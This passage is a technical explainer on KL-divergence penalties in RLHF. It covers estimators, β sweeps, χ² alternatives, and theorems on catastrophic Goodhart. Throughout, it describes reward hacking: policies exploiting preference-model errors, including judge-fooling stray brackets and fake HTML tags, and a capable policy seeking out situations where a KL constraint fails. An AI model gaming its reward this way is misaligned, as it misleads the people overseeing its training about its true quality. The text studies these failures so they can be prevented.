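The controller makes runs easier to compare, because policies trained against different preference models end up at about the same distance. But it also pushes policies outward. With a fixed β, a policy stops moving once the gain in score no longer outweighs the added penalty. With a controller, if the target is too high, β falls until the policy reaches it. In the example, a target of 5.79 nats would lower β to 0.5. Because β can change by at most 2% per update, it can also lag well behind when a policy starts exploiting the preference model. A fixed β therefore seems the better default when nobody has yet measured where quality peaks.

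### Estimating the distance during training

Computing the KL distance exactly would require a sum over every possible response, so training software estimates it from the responses the policy generates. For each token, the software takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, then adds these logarithms over the response. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the usual practice of applying the penalty at each token and the preference score only at the end. Some software averages over tokens instead of adding, which makes the same β far weaker for long responses.

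Three estimators are common, all from a 2020 blog post by John Schulman, the lead developer of PPO. If ρ is the reference model's probability for a sampled token divided by the policy's, they are

$$k_1 = -\log \rho, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log \rho)^2, \qquad k_3 = \rho - 1 - \log \rho.$$

On average k₁ and k₃ equal the true distance, but k₂ in general does not. A single value of k₁ can be negative, while k₃ never is. Suppose a policy chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45, and the reference model gives each 0.5. The true distance is 0.005 nats. Single values of k₁ have a standard deviation of 0.1, twenty times the true distance, while those of k₃ have a standard deviation of 0.0007. k₃ loses this advantage when the models are far apart. If the policy's probabilities are instead 0.9 and 0.1, k₁ and k₃ are about equally noisy, and k₂ averages 0.29 when the true distance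 is 0.37.

An accurate estimate of the distance does not guarantee that training will reduce it correctly. Changing the policy affects the average penalty by changing both the estimate for each response and how often the policy gives that response. Subtracting the estimate from the reward accounts only for the change in frequency, while adding it to the training loss accounts only for the change in the estimate. OpenAI used k₁ for InstructGPT, according to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), and DeepSeek used k₃ for DeepSeekMath, which introduced GRPO, a variant of PPO that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt. GRPO puts k₃ in the loss, while the algorithms RLOO and REINFORCE++ put k₁ in the reward, according to *SeRL* (2025).

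Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, worked out what each combination does and tested four of them:

- **k₁ in the reward** gives the correct gradient on average, because for k₁ the first effect averages to zero.
- **k₁ in the loss** has an average gradient of exactly zero for the same reason. It adds noise but no penalty, whatever the value of β.
- **k₃ in the loss** penalizes a different quantity, the forward KL divergence of each token, which swaps the roles of the two models.
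- **k₃ in the reward** gives a badly biased gradient.

The experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with β between 0.05 and 1. Training with k₃ in the reward collapsed partly or completely at every β, and k₁ in the loss made several runs unstable. Training was stable with k₁ in the reward and with k₃ in the loss, and k₁ in the reward gave the better models. At β = 0.05, Qwen's accuracy with k₁ in the reward was 6% higher in relative terms than with k₃ in the loss on mathematics tests, and 19% higher on university science questions. Llama's relative gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on science.

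These runs used automatic answer checks, so they measure stability and accuracy but not protection from an exploitable preference model. They still support putting k₁ in the reward as a default when the policy trains on its own fresh responses. Shah and colleagues did not test k₂, but *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, cites two studies that recommend k₂ over k₃ because k₃'s gradient is biased. k₂ gives the correct gradient for a single token taken alone when placed in the loss, even though its value is wrong. Judging a published recipe therefore requires knowing where the penalty enters as well as the value of β.

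### Sweeping β and choosing where to stop

The normal-distribution formula gives a rough starting point for a sweep. A policy that is to end up K nats from the reference model needs

$$\beta = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2K}},$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy score across the reference model's responses to the same prompt. If σ is 1, then β = 0.5 corresponds to 2 nats and β = 0.25 to 8 nats. The formula assumes a fully trained policy, and real scores are not exactly normal, so a sweep should cover values well to either side.

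The same formula implies that halving β should roughly quadruple the distance. In the three-response example, the first halving multiplies it by 10 and the second by more than 13. A jump this large suggests that the policy has shifted toward rare responses with unusually high scores. These might be exploits or real improvements, and reading a few dozen of them is a quick way to find out.

A developer should not choose between runs by proxy score. A smaller β lets the policy reach a higher score, so this rule would always select the weakest penalty, which in the example is β = 0.5. The developer should instead use the kinds of evidence described in the previous section, above all fresh human comparisons. If a penalty acts mainly like early stopping, as Gao and colleagues found, a single run with a light penalty and frequent checkpoints can replace much of the sweep. The developer can test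 this with one more run at a larger β. If it holds, raters should find the two policies about equally good at equal KL distances.

When comparisons can't distinguish two checkpoints, the one closer to the reference model is usually the better choice. In the example, staying at the reference model forgoes only 0.07 points of quality, while going to β = 0.5 loses almost 4. Retesting the chosen checkpoint on new prompts also makes sense, because the best of several noisy results probably benefited from luck.

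Sometimes no value of β prevents reward hacking. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy to satisfy a judge based on Qwen3-14B, with β set to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The policies showed similar reward hacking at every value when evaluated by gpt-oss-120b, a larger model that served as the gold standard.

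Other runs show that a penalty can be too weak to help or too strong to allow learning. *ARMOR* (2026) resumed training a reasoning model from its best checkpoint, which came just before further training made it worse, and used that checkpoint as the reference. Penalties on the usual KL distance did not make training both stable and productive, and at β = 1.0 learning stalled. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) studied rewarding a model for its own confidence, which tends to make models collapse. A penalty with β = 0.005 delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. If a sweep shows a similar pattern, the developer probably needs a better source of reward, since other values of β will mostly change when training fails.

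### Resetting the reference and regularizing the gradient

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested two alternatives to an ordinary KL penalty in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The first, reference resets, replaces the reference model with the current policy at regular intervals, so the penalty always measures distance from a recent version of the policy.

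In theory, resetting the reference policy should have the same effect as using a smaller β. The first round ends at a policy proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$. The second round uses this policy as its reference and multiplies by $e^{r/\beta}$ again, which gives $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{2r/\beta}$, up to normalization. After k rounds at β, the optimum is the same as after a single round at β/k. For the three responses above, two rounds at β = 1 would lead to the same disastrous policy as one round at β = 0.5.

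In practice, resets worked much better than one would expect from this argument. The researchers trained models to summarize Reddit posts and used a large preference model as the gold standard. Summaries from a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model beat the human-written ones 62.2% of the time with a tuned, fixed penalty and 78.1% of the time with resets. No fixed β matched the gold score achieved with resets. Resets also helped a larger Pythia model (from 68.5% to 76.4%) and a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model (from 54.1% to 70.2%), but not the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model (from 82.5% to 82.0%).

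Since the optimum is the same, the benefit must come from the path training takes. Ackermann and colleagues tracked the size of the gradient, which measures how steeply the expected score changes as the policy's parameters change. The gradient jumped after each reset, then shrank if training continued well after the score had levelled off. As it shrank, the preference model became more accurate on the policy's current responses. Their explanation is that exploits tend to be narrow peaks in the proxy score, where a small change in the response changes the score a lot. True quality usually changes more gradually, so a policy on a broad plateau is less likely to be exploiting an error.

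Their second method, gradient regularization, aims for such plateaus directly. It drops the KL penalty and subtracts a multiple of the squared size of the gradient:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \gamma\, \big\|\nabla J\big\|^2,$$

where J is now the expected proxy score alone and γ sets the strength. To approximate the effect of this term, the software computes the gradient, moves the parameters a small step along it and computes the gradient again. The difference between the two gradients shows how quickly the slope is changing. This raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds in one set-up, a small cost next to the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the responses.

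The researchers compared the methods on general instructions, tuning each one separately and using GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge. A Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters won 59.2% of comparisons with reference answers after gradient regularization, 52.8% with a KL penalty, 49.2% with resets and 44.2% with none of these. For the two smaller models, gradient regularization beat the KL penalty by only 1.6 percentage points. It helped most when the preference model was weak, and resets did slightly better with the most accurate preference model.

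These results are promising, but they do not yet justify replacing the KL penalty in general. The largest model tested had 3 billion parameters. In the test on general instructions, GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the training preferences and judged the results, so its biases counted as true quality. The theory assumes that responses vary continuously, which text does not. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that their method could favour a plateau where the preference model is consistently wrong. A preference for long answers might be an error of this kind, since the score would rise gradually with length instead of peaking at one odd response.

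### Keeping or dropping the penalty

The KL penalty remains standard for training against a preference model. In the September 2026 edition of his textbook, Lambert describes it as the most popular form of regularization, used in most RLHF implementations. Practice varies more in reasoning training, where the reward usually comes from an automatic check. Lambert lists Mistral's Magistral, Open-Reasoner-Zero, Skywork OR-1 and RAGEN among the recipes that removed the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues add GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, and name Kimi K2 as one that kept it. DeepSeek-R1, which did much to popularize this kind of training, also used GRPO with a penalty, according to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026). All these recipes date from 2025, and the companies behind the leading closed models rarely publish theirs.

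One argument for dropping the KL penalty is that it has less error to protect against when the reward comes from checking final answers. A preference model's scores become less reliable on unfamiliar responses, but a correct check of a final answer remains correct however strange the reasoning that led to it. Reasoning runs have also become long, and they often aim to make behaviour common that the starting model rarely shows, which the penalty discourages.

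The formula for the optimum shows how much a penalty can reduce accuracy here. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the reference model solves a problem 5% of the time. The optimal policy solves it 12.5% of the time at β = 1, 60% at β = 0.3 and 99.9% at β = 0.1. If the reference model solves a harder problem once in a thousand attempts, the optimal policy at β = 0.3 still fails 97% of the time. A moderate penalty thus blocks progress mainly on the problems where the model has most to learn. This is consistent with experiments by Shah and colleagues, in which smaller values of β gave higher accuracy.

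A small penalty can also be better than none when the reward is either 0 or 1. Many policies then achieve a perfect average reward, including some that repeat a single solution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* shows that as β approaches zero, the penalized optimum approaches the reference model's own distribution restricted to correct answers. A small penalty therefore preserves the relative frequencies of different correct solutions with little loss of accuracy.

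A KL penalty can also stabilize training. Large training systems often update the policy on responses that an older version generated, to avoid leaving hardware idle. Shah and colleagues found that such training could become unstable without a penalty, and that a β of only 0.005 stabilized it when they used k₁ in the reward or k₃ in the loss.

Automatic checks can also be wrong, and a KL penalty does not correct their errors. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that the penalty limits how far a policy moves but not in which direction.

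The clearest evidence that the type of reward matters comes from Ackermann and colleagues, who trained two Qwen2.5 models on the same school mathematics problems with two kinds of reward. One was a rule that checked the answer and its format. The other was a score from a small language model that could see the correct answer. The table gives accuracy on test problems:

| Reward and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
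|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

With the rule, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 percentage points and barely changed the larger one's. With the judge, the larger model ended up far worse than it started unless training included some form of regularization. Unregularized policies produced superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags, which led the judge to give mistakenly high scores.

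This result appears to conflict with the sweep against the Qwen3-14B judge, in which none of the penalties helped. The two experiments differ in too many ways to identify the reason, but the type of exploit may matter. Strings of stray brackets are very unlikely under the reference model, so producing them incurs a large penalty. If the Qwen3-14B judge overrated something the reference model already did fairly often, even a strong penalty would have made little difference.

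A developer whose reward comes entirely from a reliable check can reasonably start without a KL penalty and add a small one if training becomes unstable or the answers lose variety. Developers should start with a penalty when any of the reward comes from a preference model or a language-model judge, because the policy can exploit that part even if the rest is reliably checked.

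## When staying close to the reference model does not protect

A KL penalty limits how far a policy moves from the reference model, on average over the responses the policy gives. That average can stay small while one bad response becomes millions of times more common, if the policy still gives it only occasionally. How much harm this can do depends on how large the preference model's errors get.

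### A rare response with a very high score

Suppose the reference model gives some worthless response with a probability of one in a billion. Training raises this to 1% and leaves the relative probabilities of all other responses unchanged. The KL distance is

$$0.01 \ln\frac{0.01}{10^{-9}} + 0.99 \ln\frac{0.99}{1-10^{-9}} = 0.161 - 0.010 = 0.151 \text{ nats}.$$

Raising the probability of a worthless response from one in a billion to 1% adds about as much to the KL penalty as raising one of two equally likely responses from 50% to 77%. The worthless response becomes ten million times more common, but the KL formula takes the logarithm of that factor, about 16, and multiplies it by the 1% of cases in which the policy gives the response.

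If the preference model gives this response 1,000 points and other responses average about zero, the mean proxy score rises by about 10. At β = 1, the KL penalty subtracts only 0.15.

A fixed penalty would not hold the policy at 1%. Under the formula for the penalized optimum, the worthless response becomes more likely than all others combined once β falls below 1,000/ln(10⁹), or about 48. As β falls further, the KL distance climbs towards 21 nats, which a developer would probably notice. The problem is more likely to go unnoticed when a developer caps the distance, stops early or uses a controller that adjusts β, because the distance can stay small. A cap of 6 nats still lets the policy give the worthless response in 32% of answers.

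If a policy gives a response with a proxy score of 1,000 in 1% of its answers, someone who reads 100 random answers has a 37% chance of never seeing that response. Logging the highest proxy scores in each batch is a better check, because a batch of 512 answers would contain the response 99% of the time, and its score would stand out.

The χ² (chi-squared) divergence is another measure of the difference between two distributions:

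$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \frac{\big(\pi(y \mid x) - \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The χ² divergence is about 0.01²/10⁻⁹, or 100,000, for the worthless response and 0.29 for the change from 50% to 77%. The two changes have similar KL divergences, but their χ² divergences differ by a factor of more than 300,000. Several proposed repairs rely on this difference.

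### Heavy and light tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when such cheap exploits exist. They write the proxy score as true quality plus an error and ask how quickly very large values become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than every exponential:

$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx}\, P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for all } t > 0.$$

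Otherwise it is light-tailed. Power laws and lognormal distributions have heavy tails, and normal distributions have light ones.

Their first theorem is that if the reference model's scores are heavy-tailed, another distribution can have an arbitrarily high mean score at an arbitrarily small KL distance from the reference model. The proof works by making scores above a high threshold more common. Suppose the probability of a score above x is x⁻³. Scores above 1,000 then have a probability of one in a billion, and raising it to 1% adds at least 10 points to the mean at a KL distance of 0.15 nats, as in the example. Scores above a million have a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Raising that to one in 100,000 also adds at least 10 points, but at a KL distance of only 0.0003 nats.

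This fails when the scores have light tails. If the probability of a score above x were e⁻ˣ, raising the share of scores above 1,000 to 1% would require a KL distance of about 10 nats. The second theorem limits how much the average of a light-tailed score can rise at any given KL distance, and this limit shrinks to zero as the distance does. For normally distributed scores, a distance of 0.15 nats allows a rise of at most 0.55 standard deviations.

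The third theorem extends the first to language models. Adding a token to a text has only one possible result, and the preference model scores only the finished text. Some policy can therefore produce exactly the distribution of responses the proof requires.

Together, these results describe what Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If true quality is light-tailed but errors make the proxy score heavy-tailed, some policies near the reference model have enormous proxy scores but no better quality than the reference model. Training will not necessarily find these policies. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed β, the proxy score and the KL distance would more likely both keep growing, and quality might grow too. With a cap on the distance, they expect quality to end up near the reference model's.

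Their fourth theorem gives conditions under which a KL penalty works. If quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true quality grows without limit as β approaches zero. They prove similar results for keeping only responses that score above a threshold, a procedure that resembles best-of-n sampling.

Independence is a strong assumption here. It means that the size of the error has nothing to do with how good a response is. Kwa and colleagues show that a weaker assumption, that errors average zero at every level of quality, is not enough. In their example, quality follows a standard normal distribution. Errors have a standard deviation of 2 for responses within one standard deviation of average quality, and other responses have no error. The highest scores then come almost entirely from middling responses with lucky errors. (The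 paper gives the average quality under ever stricter selection as 0, though a direct calculation gives 1. Either way, quality stops improving.)

### What tests of preference models found

Kwa and colleagues examined two open preference models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model built on Pythia and Starling 7B-alpha. The Pythia model's scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores on 16,000 texts generated by a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous because one outlier might indicate a heavy tail. The Llama texts are the better test, since a policy starts from a language model.

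A sample of 16,000 texts contains almost no information about one-in-a-billion responses, so the researchers also searched for high scores directly, using Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, which repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. The best sequence it found scored only about 2.6 points above the Llama model's average, and that model would produce it about once in 10⁵⁸² attempts. A policy that used this sequence 1% of the time would gain 0.026 points at a distance of 13.35 nats from the Llama model. The same distance would be enough to keep only the best one in 630,000 of the model's ordinary responses.

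These results are evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in the two models tested, but weaker evidence about current systems, because both models are small and old. The search also covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and the tests measured the tail of the whole score instead of the error alone. Kwa and colleagues consider it unlikely, though possible, that the error is heavy-tailed when the whole score is not.

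Even when errors are light-tailed, a KL penalty may not protect against ordinary reward hacking. Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall in experiments with preference models, which the fourth theorem would rule out if errors were light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality, because the features that mistakenly raise the proxy score also make responses worse. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

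A developer can rule out the extreme case by limiting the score of each response. With a ceiling of 10 points, using the worthless response 1% of the time would add at most 0.1 to the mean score. The limit must apply to individual scores, because limiting only the average can make matters worse. Once the average is near its ceiling, the main way left to improve the objective is to reduce the KL distance, which favours rarer and more extreme exploits. A ceiling can also introduce error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose real profits are heavy-tailed, and which would lose its incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses.

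### Replacing KL with χ²

A short calculation shows why χ² is a natural measure of the risk from errors. Let e be a response's proxy score minus its true quality, with mean ē and standard deviation σₑ over the reference model's responses, and let w be the policy's probability for the response divided by the reference model's. The part of the gain in proxy score that is not real is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[(w-1)(e-\bar e)\big] \le \sigma_e \sqrt{\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})},$$

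by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, prove that no smaller bound holds if one knows only σₑ. The worthless response reaches the bound exactly. An error of 1,000 points with a probability of one in a billion contributes only 0.032 to σₑ, and multiplying this by √100,000, or 316, gives the 10 false points. An error too rare to affect the reference model's average noticeably can therefore still account for a large false gain.

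Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, built a definition of reward hacking around the same idea. They call a score a usable proxy if it has a positive correlation r with true quality over the reference model's behaviour, and they say that reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy makes the policy worse than the reference model. Writing Δ for a gain over the reference model and σ for a standard deviation under it, they prove that

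$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

If r is 0.8 and the policy gains one standard deviation of proxy score at a χ² divergence of 1, true quality has risen by at least half a standard deviation. At a χ² divergence of 4, the proxy gain would have to exceed 1.2 standard deviations to guarantee any improvement in true quality.

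The bound suggests reducing the proxy score by σ_proxy √(1 − r²) times the square root of the χ² divergence. With r = 0.8 and σ_proxy = 1, this would subtract 190 points for the worthless response, far more than the 10 points that response adds. The guarantee covers only policies for which the bound is above zero, and training may not find such a policy. It also requires an estimate of r, which depends on someone's judgment of true quality.

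The three-response example from the previous section, in which a rare exploiting response has the highest proxy score and the lowest quality, shows how the two penalties differ. The table compares the optimal policies under a KL penalty with those under a penalty of β/2 times the χ² divergence:

| | KL, β = 1 | KL, β = 0.5 | χ², β = 1 | χ², β = 0.5 | χ², β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of good response | 0.490 | 0.089 | 0.509 | 0.717 | 0.981 |
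| Probability of exploiting response | 0.089 | 0.883 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.019 |
| Mean true quality | 1.13 | −2.44 | 1.49 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

With the KL penalty, mean quality never exceeds about 1.37, whatever the value of β. The χ² penalty does better because a response's probability rises in proportion to its score instead of exponentially. The good, common response can therefore become dominant well before the exploiting response becomes frequent.

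Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, brought this idea into DPO. Where DPO uses the logarithm of the ratio w, their method, χPO, uses w + log w:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[w_+ + \log w_+] - \beta\,[w_- + \log w_-]\big),$$

where w₊ belongs to the preferred response and w₋ to the other. (They also clip the difference inside σ.) The added term corresponds to a χ² penalty, and the logarithm keeps a KL penalty alongside it. With scores between 0 and 5 and β = 0.5, a KL penalty alone lets a response become up to about 22,000 times more likely, while χPO limits the factor to roughly 11.

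Their main theorem compares the trained policy with any other policy one might have wanted. With n comparisons, the shortfall in true quality is at most proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + \chi^2(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}{n}},$$

where π\* is here the policy used for comparison. If some good policy stays close to the reference model, χPO will do nearly as well given enough data. DPO has no such guarantee, because its shortfall can depend on the worst-covered policy the model could represent. Huang and colleagues argue that overoptimization is therefore partly a fault of the algorithm: the comparisons contain enough information to avoid some bad policies, but DPO does not make use of it.

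The theorem assumes that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and that they compared responses from the reference model. Its constant grows exponentially with the range of true scores, so a developer cannot use the theorem to decide how many comparisons to collect. The best β also depends on quantities nobody knows in advance. A developer who chooses β without them still gets a guarantee, but it weakens faster as π\* moves away from the reference model.

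A χ² penalty also suppresses rare good responses. Suppose the reference model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts and the reward is 1 for a correct answer. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy solves it half the time at β = 0.145. With the χ² penalty, β has to fall to 0.002 for the same result, but in the three-response example the policy produces only the exploiting response once β falls to 0.004. Any penalty based only on probabilities treats a rare good response the same as a rare bad one.

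χ² is also hard to estimate for long responses. Suppose the reference model chooses between two equally likely tokens at each of 200 positions, and the policy shifts every choice to 60/40. The KL distance adds up across positions to about 4 nats, while 1 + χ² multiplies across them to about 2,550. A few responses with huge ratios account for most of that total, so estimates from a sample of responses will be very noisy.

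Experiments so far show at most a modest advantage for the χ² penalty over the KL penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model against a small preference model and measured quality with a larger one. The starting model scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. The best KL penalty gave 16.81 and the best χ² penalty gave 16.94. The KL result varied by 0.27 between runs, so the difference in averages could be due to chance, although the χ² results were steadier.

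Bakshi and Bose compared χ² weights with KL-style exponential weights on simulated robots. Their planner generates 256 plans close to those of a reference policy copied from recorded behaviour, then averages the plans using weights that depend on a learned score. When the planner followed the score closely, χ² weights were clearly better in only one of five set-ups. At equal KL distances the two gave similar results, so χ² seemed to help mainly by moving the policy less.

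The researchers got more reliable results by measuring the scorer's errors on the planner's own proposals. In one set-up, a scorer trained on a person's judgments agreed with 97% of held-out comparisons, yet the robot did not open the drawer in any of 20 runs. The researchers then ranked 100 pairs of the planner's proposals by true return and set the strength of the χ² penalty according to how often the scorer agreed with these rankings. On the drawer task and one other, the robot kept 86–94% of the copied policy's return.

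The drawer opened in 10 of 10 runs when another person provided the 100 rankings, but in only 5 of 10 when they came from the person whose judgments had trained the scorer. That person's rankings had made the scorer look more accurate than it was, partly because they contained many ties and partly because a scorer can share a bias with the person who trained it. Bakshi and Bose did not test language models, but their result supports using new raters to check the policy's current responses.

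### Tasks with many steps

In a longer task, small changes at each step can lead to very different situations. Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated insulin controller whose proxy reward overweights the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the reference policy at every step, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

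They therefore penalize differences in the occupancy measure, which is the share of time a policy spends taking each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. On the insulin task, the reference policy's true reward was −72.6 thousand. A χ² penalty on the occupancy measure improved this to −47.6 thousand, while the best penalties on individual actions gave −73.4 thousand or worse. They also prove that almost no penalty on individual actions can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

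A KL penalty remained competitive when applied to occupancy measures, reaching −48.9 on the insulin task and giving the best result on a simulated pandemic. But the results of Kwa and colleagues also apply to occupancy measures, so this penalty would still be vulnerable to heavy-tailed errors.

The main drawback is that nobody can compute the occupancy measure exactly for a large task. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore trained a second network to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the reference policy's and derived the penalty from its output. This network needs retraining throughout the run, and its errors carry over into the penalty. For a chatbot that gives a single response to each prompt, the occupancy measure reduces to the ordinary distribution of responses, so the extra work has no benefit. The method could matter for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, but the experiments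 did not include any.

### Penalizing departure from what the preference model knows

Staying close to the reference model is only a proxy for staying in the region where the preference model is reliable. If the comparisons include responses from several models, a policy could move well away from the reference model and still give responses like those the raters judged. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tried to measure that region directly.

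They trained the preference model both to score responses and to predict the next token of the responses in its own training data. A token counts as unsupported if its predicted probability is zero. Language models rarely give any token a probability of exactly zero, so in practice this requires a cutoff. During reinforcement learning, the algorithm estimates the future reward from each token, but replaces the estimate with the lowest possible value if the token is unsupported. In theory, the policy then improves steadily until it is the best one that uses only supported tokens.

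Unsupported tokens in a response were a useful warning sign. Dai and colleagues compared responses from training with the initial model's responses and checked the preference model's choices against those of a larger gold model. The two models agreed 75.9% of the time when responses contained only supported tokens and 58.1% when they did not. In experiments with preference models of 0.8 to 2.7 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter policy, the gold score kept rising under their method but fell under most alternatives. With the KL penalty, overoptimization began at smaller KL distances than those their method reached safely.

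The method adds little computation, but it does not correct wrong scores for familiar responses. Padding made of ordinary phrases may contain no unsupported tokens. The method would also treat a good answer that uses an unfamiliar term the same way it treats nonsense. Dai and colleagues also note that their gold model is more consistent than people are, and that prompts unlike those in the comparison data may have no well-supported answers.

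*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* measures distance inside the preference model instead. It trains the preference model to compress each response into a short list of numbers that keeps what predicts raters' choices and discards the rest. If h is this list for a response, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the lists for the reference model's responses, the penalty grows with the Mahalanobis distance

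$$\sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)},$$

which counts deviations as larger in directions where the reference model's responses vary little. The idea came from an observation on four language models and fifteen datasets: answers that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking lay far from the reference model's answers in this space, while normal answers from the trained policy did not.

Penalizing changes in a representation that keeps only what matters to raters allows changes in wording that a KL penalty would discourage. For example, a switch to American spelling should hardly change the representation. Adding this penalty improved results as judged by GPT-4, and the paper proves that the penalty is equivalent to a cautious form of reinforcement learning that lowers the scores of uncertain responses.

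A penalty in the preference model's latent space can fail because the same model is used both to score answers and to detect abnormal ones. If the compression discards the feature that makes an answer bad, the answer can get a high score and still lie close to normal ones. The method also requires a specially trained preference model. GPT-4 both identified the hacked answers and judged the results, so there is little evidence about exploits that GPT-4 would miss.

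All these penalties are weakest against bad behaviour that the reference model already shows often, such as flattery, because the trained model can do more of it without moving far from the reference model.

### When few comparisons cover a response

A policy that stays close to the reference model can also go wrong when the comparisons include only one or two examples of some response. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) describes two ways this happens with DPO and similar methods.

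A poor response can win a comparison by luck. If a good response is truly one point better than a poor one, the Bradley–Terry model gives the poor one a 27% chance of winning. Over many comparisons these upsets average out, but if the poor response appears only once and wins, nothing else in the data corrects the error, and DPO raises that response's probability.

Rashidinejad and Tian constructed a case with three possible responses and true scores between 0 and 1. More than half of the sampled responses are the best one, and the best available policy is a bounded KL distance from the reference model. Yet for any number of comparisons and any β, DPO falls more than 0.15 points below the best policy with probability at least 1/(e(1 + e)), or about 10%. This is 0.37 times 0.27, as one would expect if the poor response had at least a 37% chance of appearing exactly once. More data does not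 help here because the poor response becomes rarer as the dataset grows.

In the other failure, a good response loses comparisons by chance. The reference model is already the best available policy and often gives this response, but the comparisons rarely include it. After one or two losses, training makes the response less likely. The policy ends up more than 0.1 points worse than it started, again with a probability of at least 10%. Rashidinejad and Tian call this reward hacking too, although training moves the policy away from an underrated response instead of toward an overrated one.

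Both proofs also apply to χPO for small values of β, which seems to contradict the guarantee by Huang and colleagues. Rashidinejad and Tian explain that the guarantee assumes raters compared responses from the reference model, while their examples allow responses from other sources. They consider the assumption too restrictive because developers often reuse public datasets of other models' responses.

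As a precaution, developers who can collect new data could have raters compare the reference model's own responses, so that the responses it gives often are also common in the data. For existing datasets, Rashidinejad and Tian propose POWER-DL, which changes the objective so that the policy learns mainly from well-covered responses. It also gradually adjusts the labels of untrustworthy comparisons until they have little effect on training. Across several set-ups, its largest gains over DPO were 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 11.5 points on Arena-Hard. On school mathematics problems, accuracy held steady or improved with POWER-DL but sometimes fell sharply with DPO.

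### When the reference model only predicts good behaviour

So far, we have assumed that the reference model's own behaviour is acceptable. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, question this for reference models trained to predict what people write. They prove that when the reference is a Bayesian model that predicts a trusted person's behaviour, a KL constraint is unreliable for controlling a sufficiently advanced policy.

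Suppose a trusted person would never take some harmful action in a new situation. A predictor with no data on this person in such situations might give the action a probability of 1%. A policy that always takes the action is infinitely far from the person in KL divergence, but only ln(100), or about 4.6 nats, from the predictor. The predictor's uncertainty is reasonable in an unfamiliar situation, but it limits the KL penalty to an amount that a large enough reward can outweigh.

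This failure requires only that the reward sometimes differs from what the designers want and that the policy can find situations where the predictor is uncertain. Unlike the failure with thin comparison data, it does not depend on how raters' judgments were collected. More examples of good behaviour would reduce the uncertainty in familiar situations, but a capable policy might seek out unfamiliar ones.

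Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the systems of 2024 were too weak to show the failure exactly as the theory describes it. They trained a language model with reinforcement learning and found evidence that the formal results are plausibly relevant in practice, which is much weaker than observing the failure itself. Their premise that all leading language models were trained with a KL penalty towards a purely predictive model has also become less general, because several reasoning recipes from 2025 have no KL penalty and avoid this particular problem only by giving up the constraint.

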